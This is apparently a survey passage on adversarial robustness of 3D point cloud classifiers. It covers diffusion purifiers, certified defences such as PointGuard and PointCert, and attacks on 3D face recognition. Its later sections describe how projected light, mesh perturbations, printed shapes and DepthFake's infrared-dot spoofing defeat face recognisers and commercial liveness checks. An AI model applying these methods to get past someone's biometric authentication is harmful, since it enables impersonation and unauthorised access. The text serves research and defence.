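Suppose ᾱ is 0.99 at the end of step 2, so the noise is typically about 0.1. An attack has moved a point from 0.80 to 0.85 along some axis. After scaling, these positions become 0.796 and 0.846, which are hard to tell apart under noise of 0.1. The denoiser learned from clean shapes, so it tends to move the point to where it would lie on one. The noise must be large enough to hide the attack's changes but small enough to preserve the object. PointDP uses the first 10 of 200 steps.

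The method uses a shape code because a noisy point cloud, unlike a photograph, has no texture to guide the repair. The code is also an obvious weakness, because the encoder in step 1 processes the attacked cloud before step 2 adds the noise that covers up the attack on the points.

### PointDP's results against older purifiers

Across the study's six networks, PointDP lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and average robust accuracy was 75.9%. That figure matches the mean for two attacks, projected gradient descent and AdvPC, each under an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and an L2 limit of 1.25. The mean is 78.4% over all nine attacks in the same table, which include adding and deleting points. Both robust accuracy figures are static results.

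On the two gradient-based attacks, PointDP's robust accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher than IF-Defense's and 40.3 percentage points higher than that of the Lattice Point Classifier (LPC), published in 2022. LPC, which maps the points onto a lattice and works only with its own network, had a robust accuracy of about 36%. Earlier tests of IF-Defense and LPC had mostly used attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Sun and colleagues instead used attacks that make the largest change allowed, which are more conspicuous but harder to undo.

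PointDP's 12.6-point lead over IF-Defense is measured against the average of two versions of IF-Defense, and its lead over the better version is 10.6 points. The paper also reports that IF-Defense has 4.9 points higher clean accuracy than PointDP, but the clean figures for one version are identical to those of the undefended networks, and the other version's differ by at most 0.1 points. Other researchers found that IF-Defense lowers clean accuracy, so these figures were probably measured without the defence.

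### Attacks that take the purifier into account

*PointDP* includes two kinds of adaptive attack. The first pushes the shape code as far as possible from the code of the clean object, without using the classifier. The second attacks the classifier through the whole purification process. Storing every denoising step to compute a gradient would take a lot of memory, so this attack models the process as a continuous-time equation and solves a second equation to carry the gradient back to the input. A variant averages the gradient over several runs because the noise differs each time.

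These are averages over the six networks, calculated from the published results:

| Attack | L-infinity limit 0.05 | L2 limit 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, undefended classifier (static) | 78.5% | 75.0% |
| AdvPC, undefended classifier (static) | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| Gradient steps through the purifier | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| AutoAttack averaged over the noise | 78.1% | 74.5% |
| Gradient steps on the shape code | 81.3% | 86.3% |
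| AdvPC on the shape code | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| Nattack (black-box) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Knowing the defence gained attackers at most 1.4 points against PointDP, whereas it was enough to defeat DUP-Net completely. Either PointDP is much more robust than DUP-Net or these adaptive attacks are weak. The attacks on the shape code, which used gradient steps and an L2 limit, certainly look weak, since they left accuracy only about a point below its clean level.

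Because the adaptive and black-box attacks take a lot of computation, the study ran them on a fixed sample of 128 of the 2,468 test shapes. For a single network with 77% accuracy, this gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The sample is large enough to rule out a collapse like DUP-Net's under these attacks, but too small to rank networks or detect a modest gain by the attacker.

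The black-box check is also less informative here than it was for adversarial training. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing two outputs, and the estimate is poor because PointDP's random noise makes the outputs vary even when the input stays the same. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP depends on obfuscated gradients, but argue that this can still be a good defence if the obfuscation is complex enough, because many random steps are difficult to model. However, attackers may later find an easy way to approximate a gradient that is now hard to compute, as happened with DUP-Net. Random noise makes attacks harder, but it cannot by itself prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

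### Purifying every layer: PCLD

In *PCLD*, Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from the input to the classifier's internal features. They assume that a perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer, so they train a separate diffusion model for the features at each of several layers. Each model adds noise to the features and then removes it before the next layer processes them. The classifier needs no retraining.

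They compared the defences on five networks and six attacks. Their figures average 80.7% for IF-Defense, 79.6% for PCLD and 77.1% for PointDP, whereas *PointDP* ranked its own method above IF-Defense. Under the L2 gradient attack, IF-Defense beat both diffusion methods on all five networks. With PointNet, PointDP scored 33.7% under that attack, compared with 80.1% in its own paper. Different attack settings and diffusion models may explain the gap, but PointDP's lead over IF-Defense evidently doesn't hold in general.

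Even these figures overstate how well the diffusion methods would perform in practice, because Gülşen and colleagues searched for the best number of noise steps separately for every network and attack. For PointNet, PointDP used 10 steps against added points and 80 against deleted ones. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming has to choose one number. Gülşen and colleagues also report no adaptive attack on PCLD.

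### Training during use, and a stronger attack on the shape code

*Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps training the classifier after deployment. Its method, purified self-training, first cleans each incoming point cloud with PointDP or IF-Defense. The classifier then labels the cleaned cloud. If its confidence is above the average for the last 512 objects, the method treats the label as correct and updates the weights to fit it. Training on wrong labels could reinforce the errors, so a second loss term keeps the mean and spread of the internal features close to those of clean training data.

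As part of their evaluation, they repeated the adaptive attacks on PointDP. The most effective was AdvPC aimed at the shape code, with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate:

| | PointNet++ | CurveNet | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PointDP*: clean | 87.9% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| *PointDP*: AdvPC on the shape code | 76.8% | 72.9% | 79.8% |
| Lin and colleagues: clean | 78.0% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| Lin and colleagues: AdvPC on the classifier (static) | 62.2% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
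| Lin and colleagues: AdvPC on the shape code | 38.9% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| The same attack, with self-training added | 64.2% | 63.6% | 59.8% |

In this version of the test, knowing about the shape code made the attack much more effective, as PointDP's design would suggest. Part of the difference from the original results comes from clean accuracy, which was already six to ten points lower, probably because Lin and colleagues did not retrain the classifier on purified shapes, a step they say PointDP requires. But the attack also lowered accuracy by a further 31 to 39 points, compared with 7 to 15 points in the original study. The figure of 75.9% is therefore no longer a safe estimate of PointDP's robust accuracy against an attacker who knows how it works, although the defense did not collapse.

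PointDP did much worse on scanned objects. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, it correctly classified only 45% to 48% of clean scans and 16% to 23% of scans under the attack on the shape code. IF-Defense had a similar problem with scans, probably for the same reason. Self-training raised clean accuracy on scans to between 51% and 61%, which suggests that part of the loss came from a mismatch between the repaired scans and the classifier's training data.

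Self-training improved robust accuracy in all three columns of the table, but the attacker in these tests saw only the classifier's original weights, not the weights as they changed. The black-box attacks, which query the system's outputs, provide a partial check, and self-training still helped against them on a sample of 512 shapes. Self-training also creates another risk, because attacked objects become training data. Lin and colleagues included streams in which four out of five batches were adversarial, and accuracy still improved, but those examples targeted the frozen classifier. A harder test would include an attacker who tries to steer the updates with objects designed to receive confident wrong labels.

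None of these defences guarantees robustness. Sun and colleagues write that they cannot rule out a future attack that breaks PointDP. They planned to combine it with randomized smoothing, which can prove that a classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation below a certain size.

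## Defences that come with a proof: PointGuard and PointCert

Randomized smoothing is one kind of certified defence. For each point cloud, a certified defence outputs a class and a limit, such as 30 points, with a proof that no change to 30 or fewer points will alter the class. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, so it rules out the kind of collapse that DUP-Net suffered under an adaptive attack, but only for the attacks it covers.

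Certified accuracy at *r* points is the share of test objects that the defence classifies correctly and whose certificate covers at least *r* changed points. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size. Robust accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on that worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist.

The certificate still helps when a deployed system receives a cloud that an attacker may already have altered. If the certificate for that cloud covers changes to 30 points and the attacker changed no more than 30, the clean cloud is within the certified range and would have produced the same answer. That answer can still be wrong if the classifier misjudges the clean cloud.

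### PointGuard: a vote among random subsamples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies many small random subsamples of a point cloud and outputs the most common class. An attacker who changes a few points can influence only the subsamples that contain at least one of those points.

Take a cloud of 1,024 points, of which the attacker moves 10, and subsamples of 16 points. The probability that a subsample misses all 10 is

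$$\binom{1014}{16}\Big/\binom{1024}{16}\approx 0.854.$$

The attacker can therefore influence 14.6% of the votes. In the worst case, all of these votes switch from the leading class, "chair", to the runner-up, "table". "Chair" then loses 14.6 percentage points and "table" gains as many, so the answer is safe if the lead was more than 29.3 points. If "chair" has 70% of the votes and "table" has 20%, the certificate covers 18 moved points, but if the split is 55% to 30%, it covers fewer than 10.

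Deletion is easier to withstand than addition because it removes votes without creating new ones. A lead of 0.146 is enough against 10 deletions, and 0.170 is enough against 10 additions. Liu and colleagues prove that these limits are the best possible without assumptions about the classifier.

A cloud of 1,024 points has about 6 × 10³⁴ possible subsamples of 16, far too many to classify. PointGuard classifies a random sample of 10,000 and computes confidence limits for each label's true share of the vote. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and at the default setting the chance that the limits are wrong is at most one in 10,000 for each cloud.

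Smaller subsamples are less likely to contain a changed point but harder to recognise, so they increase robustness and reduce accuracy on clean objects. Liu and colleagues train the classifier on subsamples to limit this drop in accuracy, and describe what remains of it as slight. With PointNet as the classifier and ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, they certify 69.7% of objects against 30 moved points. An actual attack of that size reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%.

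When points are deleted, PointGuard's certified accuracy is only about three to four percentage points below DUP-Net's accuracy under one particular attack. DUP-Net's accuracy was 76.1% with 50 points deleted, 67.7% with 100 and 57.7% with 150, while PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. PointGuard's figures hold for every possible choice of points to delete.

### PointCert: one group for every point

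In PointGuard, the same point can appear in many subsamples. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, divide the cloud into groups that do not overlap:

1. Write each point's coordinates as a string of text and put it through a hash function, which turns any text into a large, random-looking number.
2. Divide that number by the number of groups, 400 by default. The remainder decides the point's group.
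3. Classify every group that is not empty, and output the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

A point's group depends only on its own coordinates, so adding or deleting a point leaves all the others in their groups. Either change affects one group and can change at most one vote. Moving a point is equivalent to deleting it and adding it at new coordinates. The new coordinates usually have a different remainder, so the move affects two groups and may change two votes.

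Suppose that 300 groups vote "chair" and 60 vote "table", and that "chair" wins ties. Each vote that switches from "chair" to "table" cuts the lead of 240 by two. The answer is therefore safe against 120 added or deleted points, or 60 moved ones. In general, if *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the votes for the top two classes, the certificate covers

$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{M_1-M_2}{2\tau}\right\rfloor$$

points, where τ is 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for moves. (If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller.) An attacker who knows the hash function can choose which groups to hit, but the count already assumes the worst choice.

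This guarantee is deterministic because PointCert classifies every group, so it doesn't have to estimate vote shares from a random sample. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes PointGuard repeatable too, but Zhang and colleagues found that its certified accuracy was then low. With a fixed seed, a single added point can change every subsample in the worst case.

With 10,000 points and 400 groups, each group has about 25 points. A classifier trained on whole objects does poorly on so few points, and Zhang and colleagues got the best results by training it on groups. For customers who cannot retrain the classifier, the researchers suggest putting a network in front of it that fills in the missing points. This worked better than the original classifier alone, but worse than retraining.

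### How many points can they certify?

These are certified accuracies on ModelNet40, all with PointNet:

| Defence | Points in the cloud | Change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, subsamples of 16 | 2,048 | 30 moved | 69.7% |
| PointGuard, subsamples of 16 | 2,048 | 50 deleted | 73.4% |
| PointGuard, subsamples of 16 | 2,048 | 150 deleted | 53.5% |
| PointGuard, subsamples of 256 | 10,000 | 50 changed in any way | 0% |
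| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | 50 changed in any way | 79% |

The last two rows are Zhang and colleagues' own comparison. PointGuard's 0% results from their choice of 256-point subsamples, which they made so that the two defences would have similar accuracy on clean objects. At that size, a subsample of a 10,000-point cloud avoids all 50 changed points only about 27% of the time. The attacker can therefore influence most of the votes, and no lead is large enough to guarantee the result. Even a unanimous vote can be certified against at most 26 moved points. With smaller subsamples, PointGuard could certify against more moved points, but Zhang and colleagues report that its clean accuracy was then much lower than PointCert's. PointCert therefore offers the better trade-off in their tests, though the gap at exactly 50 points exaggerates its advantage.

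The two papers also use clouds of different sizes, so their counts of changed points are not directly comparable. Fifty points are 0.5% of a 10,000-point cloud, whereas 30 points are 1.5% of a 2,048-point cloud. Zhang and colleagues state that PointCert still does better when all the methods receive smaller clouds.

PointCert requires less computation than PointGuard. It classifies 400 small groups per cloud, which takes less than 0.51 seconds, while PointGuard classifies 10,000 subsamples. Half a second is still slow for a vehicle, and about 250 times as long as the APC purifier takes.

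Zhang and colleagues also tested the defences against attacks adapted to the voting. Changing a single point out of 10,000 substantially reduced an undefended network's accuracy, partly because the attacker could put a point at any distance from the object. PointCert withstood the adapted attacks better than PointGuard, except when the attacker deleted thousands of points. Deleting that many makes PointCert's groups too small to recognise, while PointGuard's subsamples keep their full size.

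### Small shifts of every point

The proofs for PointGuard and PointCert limit how many points can change but not how far they can move. Most of the iterative attacks move nearly every point a little. If each of 256 points moves by 0.003, the total L2 distance is only 0.048, but all 256 points count as changed under both defences. In PointCert, even a shift in the last decimal place gives a point a new hash, so this attack reassigns almost the whole cloud. The proof then no longer applies, though the vote may well come out the same.

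Randomized smoothing suits this kind of attack better. The defence classifies many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. If the leading class has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂, the answer stays the same for every shift with a total L2 distance of up to

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 1.28σ.

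*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) certified 84.2% of objects against a total shift of 0.05 and 77.3% against 0.1, using a PointNet that takes 256 points. These certificates cover much smaller shifts than the attacks in common use. The first attack by Xiang and colleagues needed a total shift of 0.30 on average on clouds of 1,024 points, and *PointDP* used a limit of 1.25.

Smoothing cannot certify against added or deleted points, because the formula compares two clouds with the same number of points. It also does badly when a few points may move anywhere. Liu and colleagues report that it certified no objects against 30 moved points, but their settings made this inevitable. They used σ = 0.5 and allowed each point to move by up to 3.46, the diagonal of the cube around the object. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies received the same label, the certified limit would be about 1.5, less than the distance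 a single point could move.

A more recent proposal has a gap in its proof. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, group points by their dominant frequency on a graph of neighbours, classify 32 overlapping groups and take a vote. They claim certificates for total shifts of up to about 0.12, and describe their method as the first to certify such shifts, although Chu and colleagues had done so three years earlier. They argue that a small shift leaves every point in its group. But the points inside each group still move, which can change the classifier's vote, and this is the problem the certificate is meant to solve. One step also relies on the inequality 2*x* + *x*² < *x*/2, which is false for every positive *x*. The reported certified accuracies are therefore not guarantees unless someone repairs the proof.

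### Rotations, twists and stretches

The limits above cover only tiny rotations. A single angle describes a rotation about the vertical axis, so Chu and colleagues apply the noise to that angle instead of the coordinates. They classify many randomly rotated copies of the point cloud and use the same formula, with σ in degrees. If σ is 20 degrees and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the formula certifies every rotation of up to about 26 degrees.

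This works because turning an object about one axis by 10 degrees and then by 20 is the same as turning it by 30. Rotations about different axes do not add up this simply, so Chu and colleagues go back to adding noise to the coordinates and certify a grid of sample rotations. The grid is fine enough that any rotation between samples differs from the nearest one by only a small shift, which the certificate for shifts covers.

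They compared their results with DeepG3D, a method from 2021 that follows the range of possible values through each layer of the network. These are some of the certified accuracies for a PointNet that takes 64 points:

| Transformation | Range | TPC | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotation, any axis | up to 5° | 78.5% | – |
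| Rotation, any axis | up to 15° | 55.5% | – |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Any linear map | up to 0.2 | 59.9% | – |

(A dash means that DeepG3D could not handle the case. TPC's certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, while DeepG3D's are deterministic.)

DeepG3D's ranges become looser as the cloud grows, so its certified accuracy for rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis fell from 79.1% with 64 points to 32.3% with 1,024. TPC's certified accuracy rose to 90.5%, because a PointNet classifies the noisy copies more reliably when it is given more points.

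The certificate for the vertical axis covers every rotation, which is useful for objects that stand on a floor or a road. The certificate for arbitrary axes is much weaker and, at 15 degrees, leaves nearly half the objects without a guarantee. The last row comes closest to covering CTRI, the attack that rotates and stretches objects, but the limit of 0.2 allows only a stretch of 20% along one axis or a rotation of about 8 degrees.

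### From one object to a road scene

A certificate for a car's object detector also has to cover the position of the box it draws around each object. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, and one that uses LiDAR alone, against an attacker who may turn the car in front or change its distance. The defence adds noise to the image and the points, runs the detector many times and takes the median of each output. It then calculates how low the detector's confidence can fall, and how little its box can overlap the true one, over the whole range of angles or distances.

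In the CARLA driving simulator, Huang and colleagues' best certified detection accuracy under rotation was 100%. Their best result for box overlap was 53.23%, so it is easier to guarantee that the detector notices the car than that it places the car correctly. Both results assume that, within a very small range of angles, the scan changes no more than it does at the ends of the range. They checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it. The certificate covers a real car that turns or brakes but not false points, and the noise again requires a fixed number of points.

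### Generated shapes and thousands of added points

Every certificate compares an altered cloud with an original, but AdvGCGAN's shapes have no original. A certificate could even make a wrong answer seem more reliable. If 390 of PointCert's 400 groups vote "table" for a generated chair, the defence outputs "table" with a guarantee that moving nearly 100 points could not change the answer.

A LiDAR spoofer can add thousands of points, but with 400 groups, PointCert can cover at most 200 added points, and only if the vote is unanimous. Covering 2,000 would take at least 4,000 groups, which leaves two or three points per group in a cloud of 10,000. PointGuard's subsamples would also be limited to three points, too few for any classifier to tell a chair from a table or a car from a truck.

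## 3D face recognition: attacks through projected light and on the face surface

A 3D face-recognition camera computes its point cloud from light that the face reflects, so an attacker standing in front of it can alter the points by changing the light or wearing something on the face. The attacks on ModelNet40 edited the point cloud directly, which this attacker cannot do.

### From projected light to an identity

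In the type of structured-light camera that Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DepthFake*, describe, a projector casts tens of thousands of infrared dots. The camera stores a picture of the same dots on a flat surface at a known distance *d*<sub>ref</sub>. On a face, a dot appears Δ*x* pixels away from its stored position, and its depth is

$$d=\frac{d_{\text{ref}}\,L f}{L f-d_{\text{ref}}\,\Delta x},$$

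where *L* is the distance between projector and camera and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose *Lf* is 45 and the reference distance is 0.6 metres. A shift of one pixel then changes the depth from 0.600 to 0.608 metres. Two people's noses may differ by less than those 8 millimetres, so small errors in the pattern matter.

Other systems project stripes that fade smoothly from bright to dark. The camera takes *N* pictures while the stripes move sideways in equal steps. The brightness *I<sub>n</sub>* of a pixel in these pictures gives its phase, which is its position within one stripe:

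$$\phi=\arctan\frac{\sum_n I_n\sin(2\pi n/N)}{\sum_n I_n\cos(2\pi n/N)}.$$

With four pictures, the phase is the arctangent of (*I*₁ − *I*₃)/(*I*₀ − *I*₂). A pixel with brightness 0.85, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.30 has a phase of about 30 degrees, a twelfth of the way across the stripe. A lamp that adds 0.1 to all four pictures leaves the phase unchanged, because the differences stay the same. Extra patterns identify which stripe the pixel belongs to, and triangulation then gives the depth. Some newer systems use a neural network to estimate the phase from a single picture, which is quicker but does not cancel out steady light in this way.

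An authentication system usually computes a list of features from the new scan and accepts the person if the list is close enough to the one stored at enrolment. Many research models instead have one output class per person, as a ModelNet40 classifier has one per kind of object, so they must assign even a stranger's face to someone in the training set.

### Three uses of depth

Some recognisers process the point cloud directly with networks such as PointNet. Others take a depth image, a grid in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. An attacker can add points to a cloud or move them in any direction, but a depth image has one value per pixel, so the attacker can change only the depth.

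Many commercial systems use depth only to check liveness, meaning whether a real person is present. Depth helps expose a printed photograph because the paper is flat. In the standard design that Wu and colleagues describe, the system finds the face, checks liveness using the colour and depth images, and then compares identity using only the colour image, which has a higher resolution. Fooling the depth camera can make such a system accept a photograph as a real person, but it cannot change whom the system recognises.

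It is hard to tell which of these uses a particular product relies on. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, write that Apple's Face ID authenticates users with 3D data from a structured-light camera. Wu and colleagues also list Face ID as a structured-light system, but they discuss depth as a liveness check. Chen (2019), in *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, gives what appears to be Apple's own description of Face ID, which checks the direction of the user's gaze and then uses neural networks for matching and anti-spoofing. The description does not specify how much the matching depends on depth. Wu and colleagues also mention face authentication for payments, but a payment terminal could use depth in any of the three ways.

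### Corrupting the points with light

Li and colleagues attacked face recognition based on depth data. They call their untargeted attack dodging and their targeted attack impersonation. A printed adversarial object can alter a surface only slightly, but projected light can make the camera record points well in front of or behind the face.

Li and colleagues designed two versions. One changes the stripes that the system's own projector casts, so the attacker needs control of the device. The other adds light from a second projector and targets systems that use a single picture. The formula above suggests they chose this target because steady extra light cancels out when a system combines several pictures.

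Both versions work backwards from the recogniser to find the light to project. Ordinary reconstruction matches each camera pixel to a whole-numbered column of the projected image, and this rounding blocks the gradient. Li and colleagues therefore optimise the phase, which varies smoothly, and round only at the end. They also let each point move only along the camera's line of sight, which changes its depth while keeping it at the same pixel.

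For the version that changes the stripes, let φ be the true phase map of the face and φ′ the altered one. The search minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{T}\ f\Big(M\big(N(T(h(\phi')))\big)\Big)+\lambda\sum_{u,v}S(u,v)\,\big|\phi'(u,v)-\phi(u,v)\big|.$$

Here *h* converts the phase into points, *T* randomly rotates and shifts the head, *N* resamples and rescales the cloud, and *M* is the recogniser. *f* is a score loss like the one in the Carlini–Wagner attack. Averaging over *T* helps the attack work despite small head movements. The second term sums the changes at all pixels (*u*, *v*), which favours changing only a few pixels.

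The weight *S* penalises changes more where Li and colleagues expect people to notice them. It is the sum of two maps. The first is highest at the centre of the face and falls towards the edges. The second is the inverse of the number of measured points in a small patch of the image. After resampling, steep areas have more points per patch than flat ones. In the second map, a patch of cheek with two points gets a value of 1/2, and a patch on the side of the nose with ten points gets 1/10. The two maps partly conflict at the nose because it is central but steep.

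Li and colleagues did not test the weights on viewers, and it is unclear what a viewer would look at. People near the device would see the light on the face, if it were visible at all, while the weights describe changes in the reconstructed surface. The added-light version also penalises the distance between the true and reconstructed faces and simulates how skin reflects the two projectors' light. The reflection model is simple, so it can only approximate translucent skin.

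### Results on screen and on ten people

The recognisers learned from three public collections of structured-light scans, with 105, 52 and over 400 people, and from ten people whom Li and colleagues scanned themselves. These are the simulated success rates for the version that changes the stripes, with two earlier attacks for comparison:

| Network | Dodging, light attack | Impersonation, light attack | Impersonation, Carlini–Wagner | Impersonation, neighbour penalty |
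|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95% | 62% | 57% | 52% |
| PointNet++, one scale | 93% | 37% | 42% | 45% |
| PointNet++, several scales | 99% | 26% | 32% | 38% |
| DGCNN | 96% | 55% | 43% | 16% |
| CurveNet | 97% | 57% | 48% | 27% |

Impersonation succeeded 47% of the time on average, only three percentage points more than with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Li and colleagues write that only the attack with the neighbour penalty beat theirs, but the Carlini–Wagner attack also did better on both versions of PointNet++. Their method has a clearer advantage in how little it changes the face. For impersonation, the average error in the reconstructed face was less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Li and colleagues also present the method as an attack on FR3DNet, which takes depth images, but they report no success rate for it in the main text.

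In the physical test on ten people, both versions achieved 90% for dodging and 40% for impersonation. If each person counts once, those rates represent nine and four successes, and the true rate for impersonation could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack can "deceive real-world systems". This is true of a real camera and real faces, but they built the structured-light system themselves and did not test any product.

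An attacker without access to the recogniser would have to rely on transfer from another network. Dodging examples made against one of the five networks fooled another 17% to 54% of the time, with an average of 32%, compared with 18% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Transfer is easier for dodging than for impersonation because any wrong identity counts as success.

People can also use dodging to protect themselves. *Face De-Identification*, a July 2026 survey of ways to prevent recognition, counts an attack with the same two versions among privacy methods and groups it with other uses of adversarial lighting.

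### Keeping every point on the face

The usual limits on how far an attack can move points work less well for faces than for furniture. If a head with a radius of 12 centimetres is scaled to a radius of 1, a limit of 0.01 on each coordinate lets every point move up to 1.2 millimetres along each axis, in or out of the skin. Movements of this size make a smooth face look rough. Expressions also differ by small movements of the lips, cheeks and brows, so a coordinated shift of points could turn one expression into another, and the network's new answer might then be correct.

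An L2 limit of 1.25 would let an attack move 100 points by 0.125 each, an eighth of the head's radius. *ε-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues, 2024) shows examples in which such an attack leaves holes in the face and moves points into the empty space of an open mouth.

Their own attack targets networks that recognise facial expressions. It starts with one point at the centre of each small triangle in the face's mesh. Like the surface attack by Liu, Yu and Su, it projects every step onto the plane of that triangle. If a step takes the point outside its triangle, the attack brings it back in one of two ways. Central projection moves the point towards the triangle's centre until it reaches an edge. Perpendicular projection moves it to the nearest position in the triangle. In a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3), the centre is (2, 1). If a step moves the point to (5, 2),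 central projection brings it back to (3.2, 1.4) and perpendicular projection to (4.4, 0.8). These positions are 1.3 and 2.4 units from the start, so perpendicular projection lets the attacker move the point further. The parameter ε shrinks the permitted triangle around its centre, and at 0.5 the triangle is half as wide.

Cengiz and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of faces, always on people whom the networks had not seen in training. These are the accuracies with full-sized triangles:

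| Network | Faces | People in test | Clean | Central | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | CoMA | 2 | 79.2% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| DGCNN | Bosphorus | 14 | 69.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DGCNN | FaceWarehouse | 24 | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PointNet | CoMA | 2 | 71.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| PointNet | Bosphorus | 14 | 60.7% | 19.0% | 7.1% |
| PointNet | FaceWarehouse | 24 | 89.0% | 14.4% | 1.7% |

The abstract gives success rates of 99.72% for DGCNN and 97.06% for PointNet. These are the average errors under the perpendicular attack, so they include faces that the networks misclassified without any attack. Excluding those faces changes the rates only slightly, to about 99.7% and 95.5%. Ordinary projected gradient attacks reduced every accuracy in the table to zero within about five steps, but they changed the faces more. Their average L2 distances were 1.28 and 0.97, compared with 0.71 for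 the perpendicular attack and 0.63 for the central one. Cengiz and colleagues claim that the ordinary attacks moved the points at least 1.5 times as far as theirs did, but 0.97 is only 1.4 times 0.71.

The attack preserves the shape because every point stays on the original surface. It is less clear why it succeeds so often. The similar attack by Liu, Yu and Su succeeded only about a quarter of the time on ModelNet40. The expression attack took 250 steps instead of ten, and expressions are harder to tell apart than furniture. The networks had also been trained on points at the centres of the triangles, so points anywhere else were unlike their training data. A test with a random point in each triangle would separate this effect from that of the attack, but Cengiz and colleagues do not report one.

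The attack is also digital only. It needs a mesh, and the attacker has to change the coordinates after the sensor has measured them. The light attack cannot easily reproduce it, because projected light moves points along the camera's line of sight, which lifts them off a surface that faces the camera.

### Shapes worn on the face

An attacker can also change the surface in front of the camera. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) presents AT3D, a method for making coloured, 3D-printed shapes that the attacker pastes on the face. The shapes are meant to fool commercial recognisers whose internals are unknown and to pass their anti-spoofing checks.

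Adjusting each vertex of the mesh separately produced shapes that transferred poorly to other recognisers. AT3D instead changes the coefficients of a 3D morphable model, which describes a face with a small set of numbers. Changing one coefficient moves many vertices together, so the optimisation is less likely to overfit to a single network.

An earlier method, Face3DAdv, trains adversarial patches under simulated changes of head position and lighting. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) includes 3D face-recognition models among its targets and reports that the patches pass a commercial liveness service more consistently. Both methods present the camera with a real object that has depth, so a check designed to reject flat photographs may accept it.

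### Few defences, and few studies of 3D faces

Li and colleagues test no defence in their main text. Cengiz and colleagues suggest adversarial training, outlier removal and DUP-Net, but test none of them. Outlier removal might catch isolated false points that projected light puts in front of a face. It is less promising against the expression attack, which leaves no points floating off the surface. Surface repair is also risky for faces, because a network trained to produce typical shapes may smooth away the small differences that identify a person.

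Research on attacking face recognition mostly concerns ordinary images. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024. Its table of datasets lists only one study that used 3D face data, and that study used the same three datasets as Li and colleagues. Projected-light attacks also have a longer history against ordinary cameras. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) tested them on 50 people, and *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) improved the simulation of how skin and cameras respond to the projected light.

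The newest work on 3D faces, *3D FaceShell* (Bondurant, Das and colleagues, 2026), changes the appearance of a digital face avatar but not its shape. To protect privacy, it adds a nearly invisible layer so that vision-language models, which describe images in words, misjudge attributes such as age. Most of the evidence on attacks and defences for point clouds therefore still comes from chairs, aeroplanes and other objects, and it may not carry over to faces.

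### Commercial systems that accepted a photograph

The strongest evidence that commercial depth-based systems are vulnerable comes from DepthFake, which attacks the liveness check. The attacker uses a neural network to estimate the depth of the victim's face from an ordinary photograph, then projects infrared dots onto a print of the photograph, shifting them as a real face would. The depth camera calculates depth from the shifted dots, so it registers the contours of a face on flat paper. Matching the victim's identity is easier, because the photograph shows the victim.

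Wu and colleagues tested the attack in the laboratory with 50 users, on face-authentication systems from Tencent, Baidu and 3DiVi and on one commercial access-control device. It succeeded 79.4% of the time when the liveness check used only depth. When the system also checked the colour image for signs of a print, the attacker had to alter the photograph as well, and the success rate fell to 59.4%. This experiment tests products better than Li and colleagues' does, but it shows that the systems accepted false depth, not that a point-cloud recogniser mistook one person for another.

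The attacker needs a photograph of the victim, physical access to the device and a depth camera of the same model to learn the dot pattern. The attacker also needs the system's confidence scores to alter the photograph. A lock that only accepts or refuses would not provide these scores, so the 59.4% may not apply to it. Wu and colleagues recommend random dot patterns, which would stop an attacker from preparing the false depth in advance, and liveness checks that can recognise forged depth.

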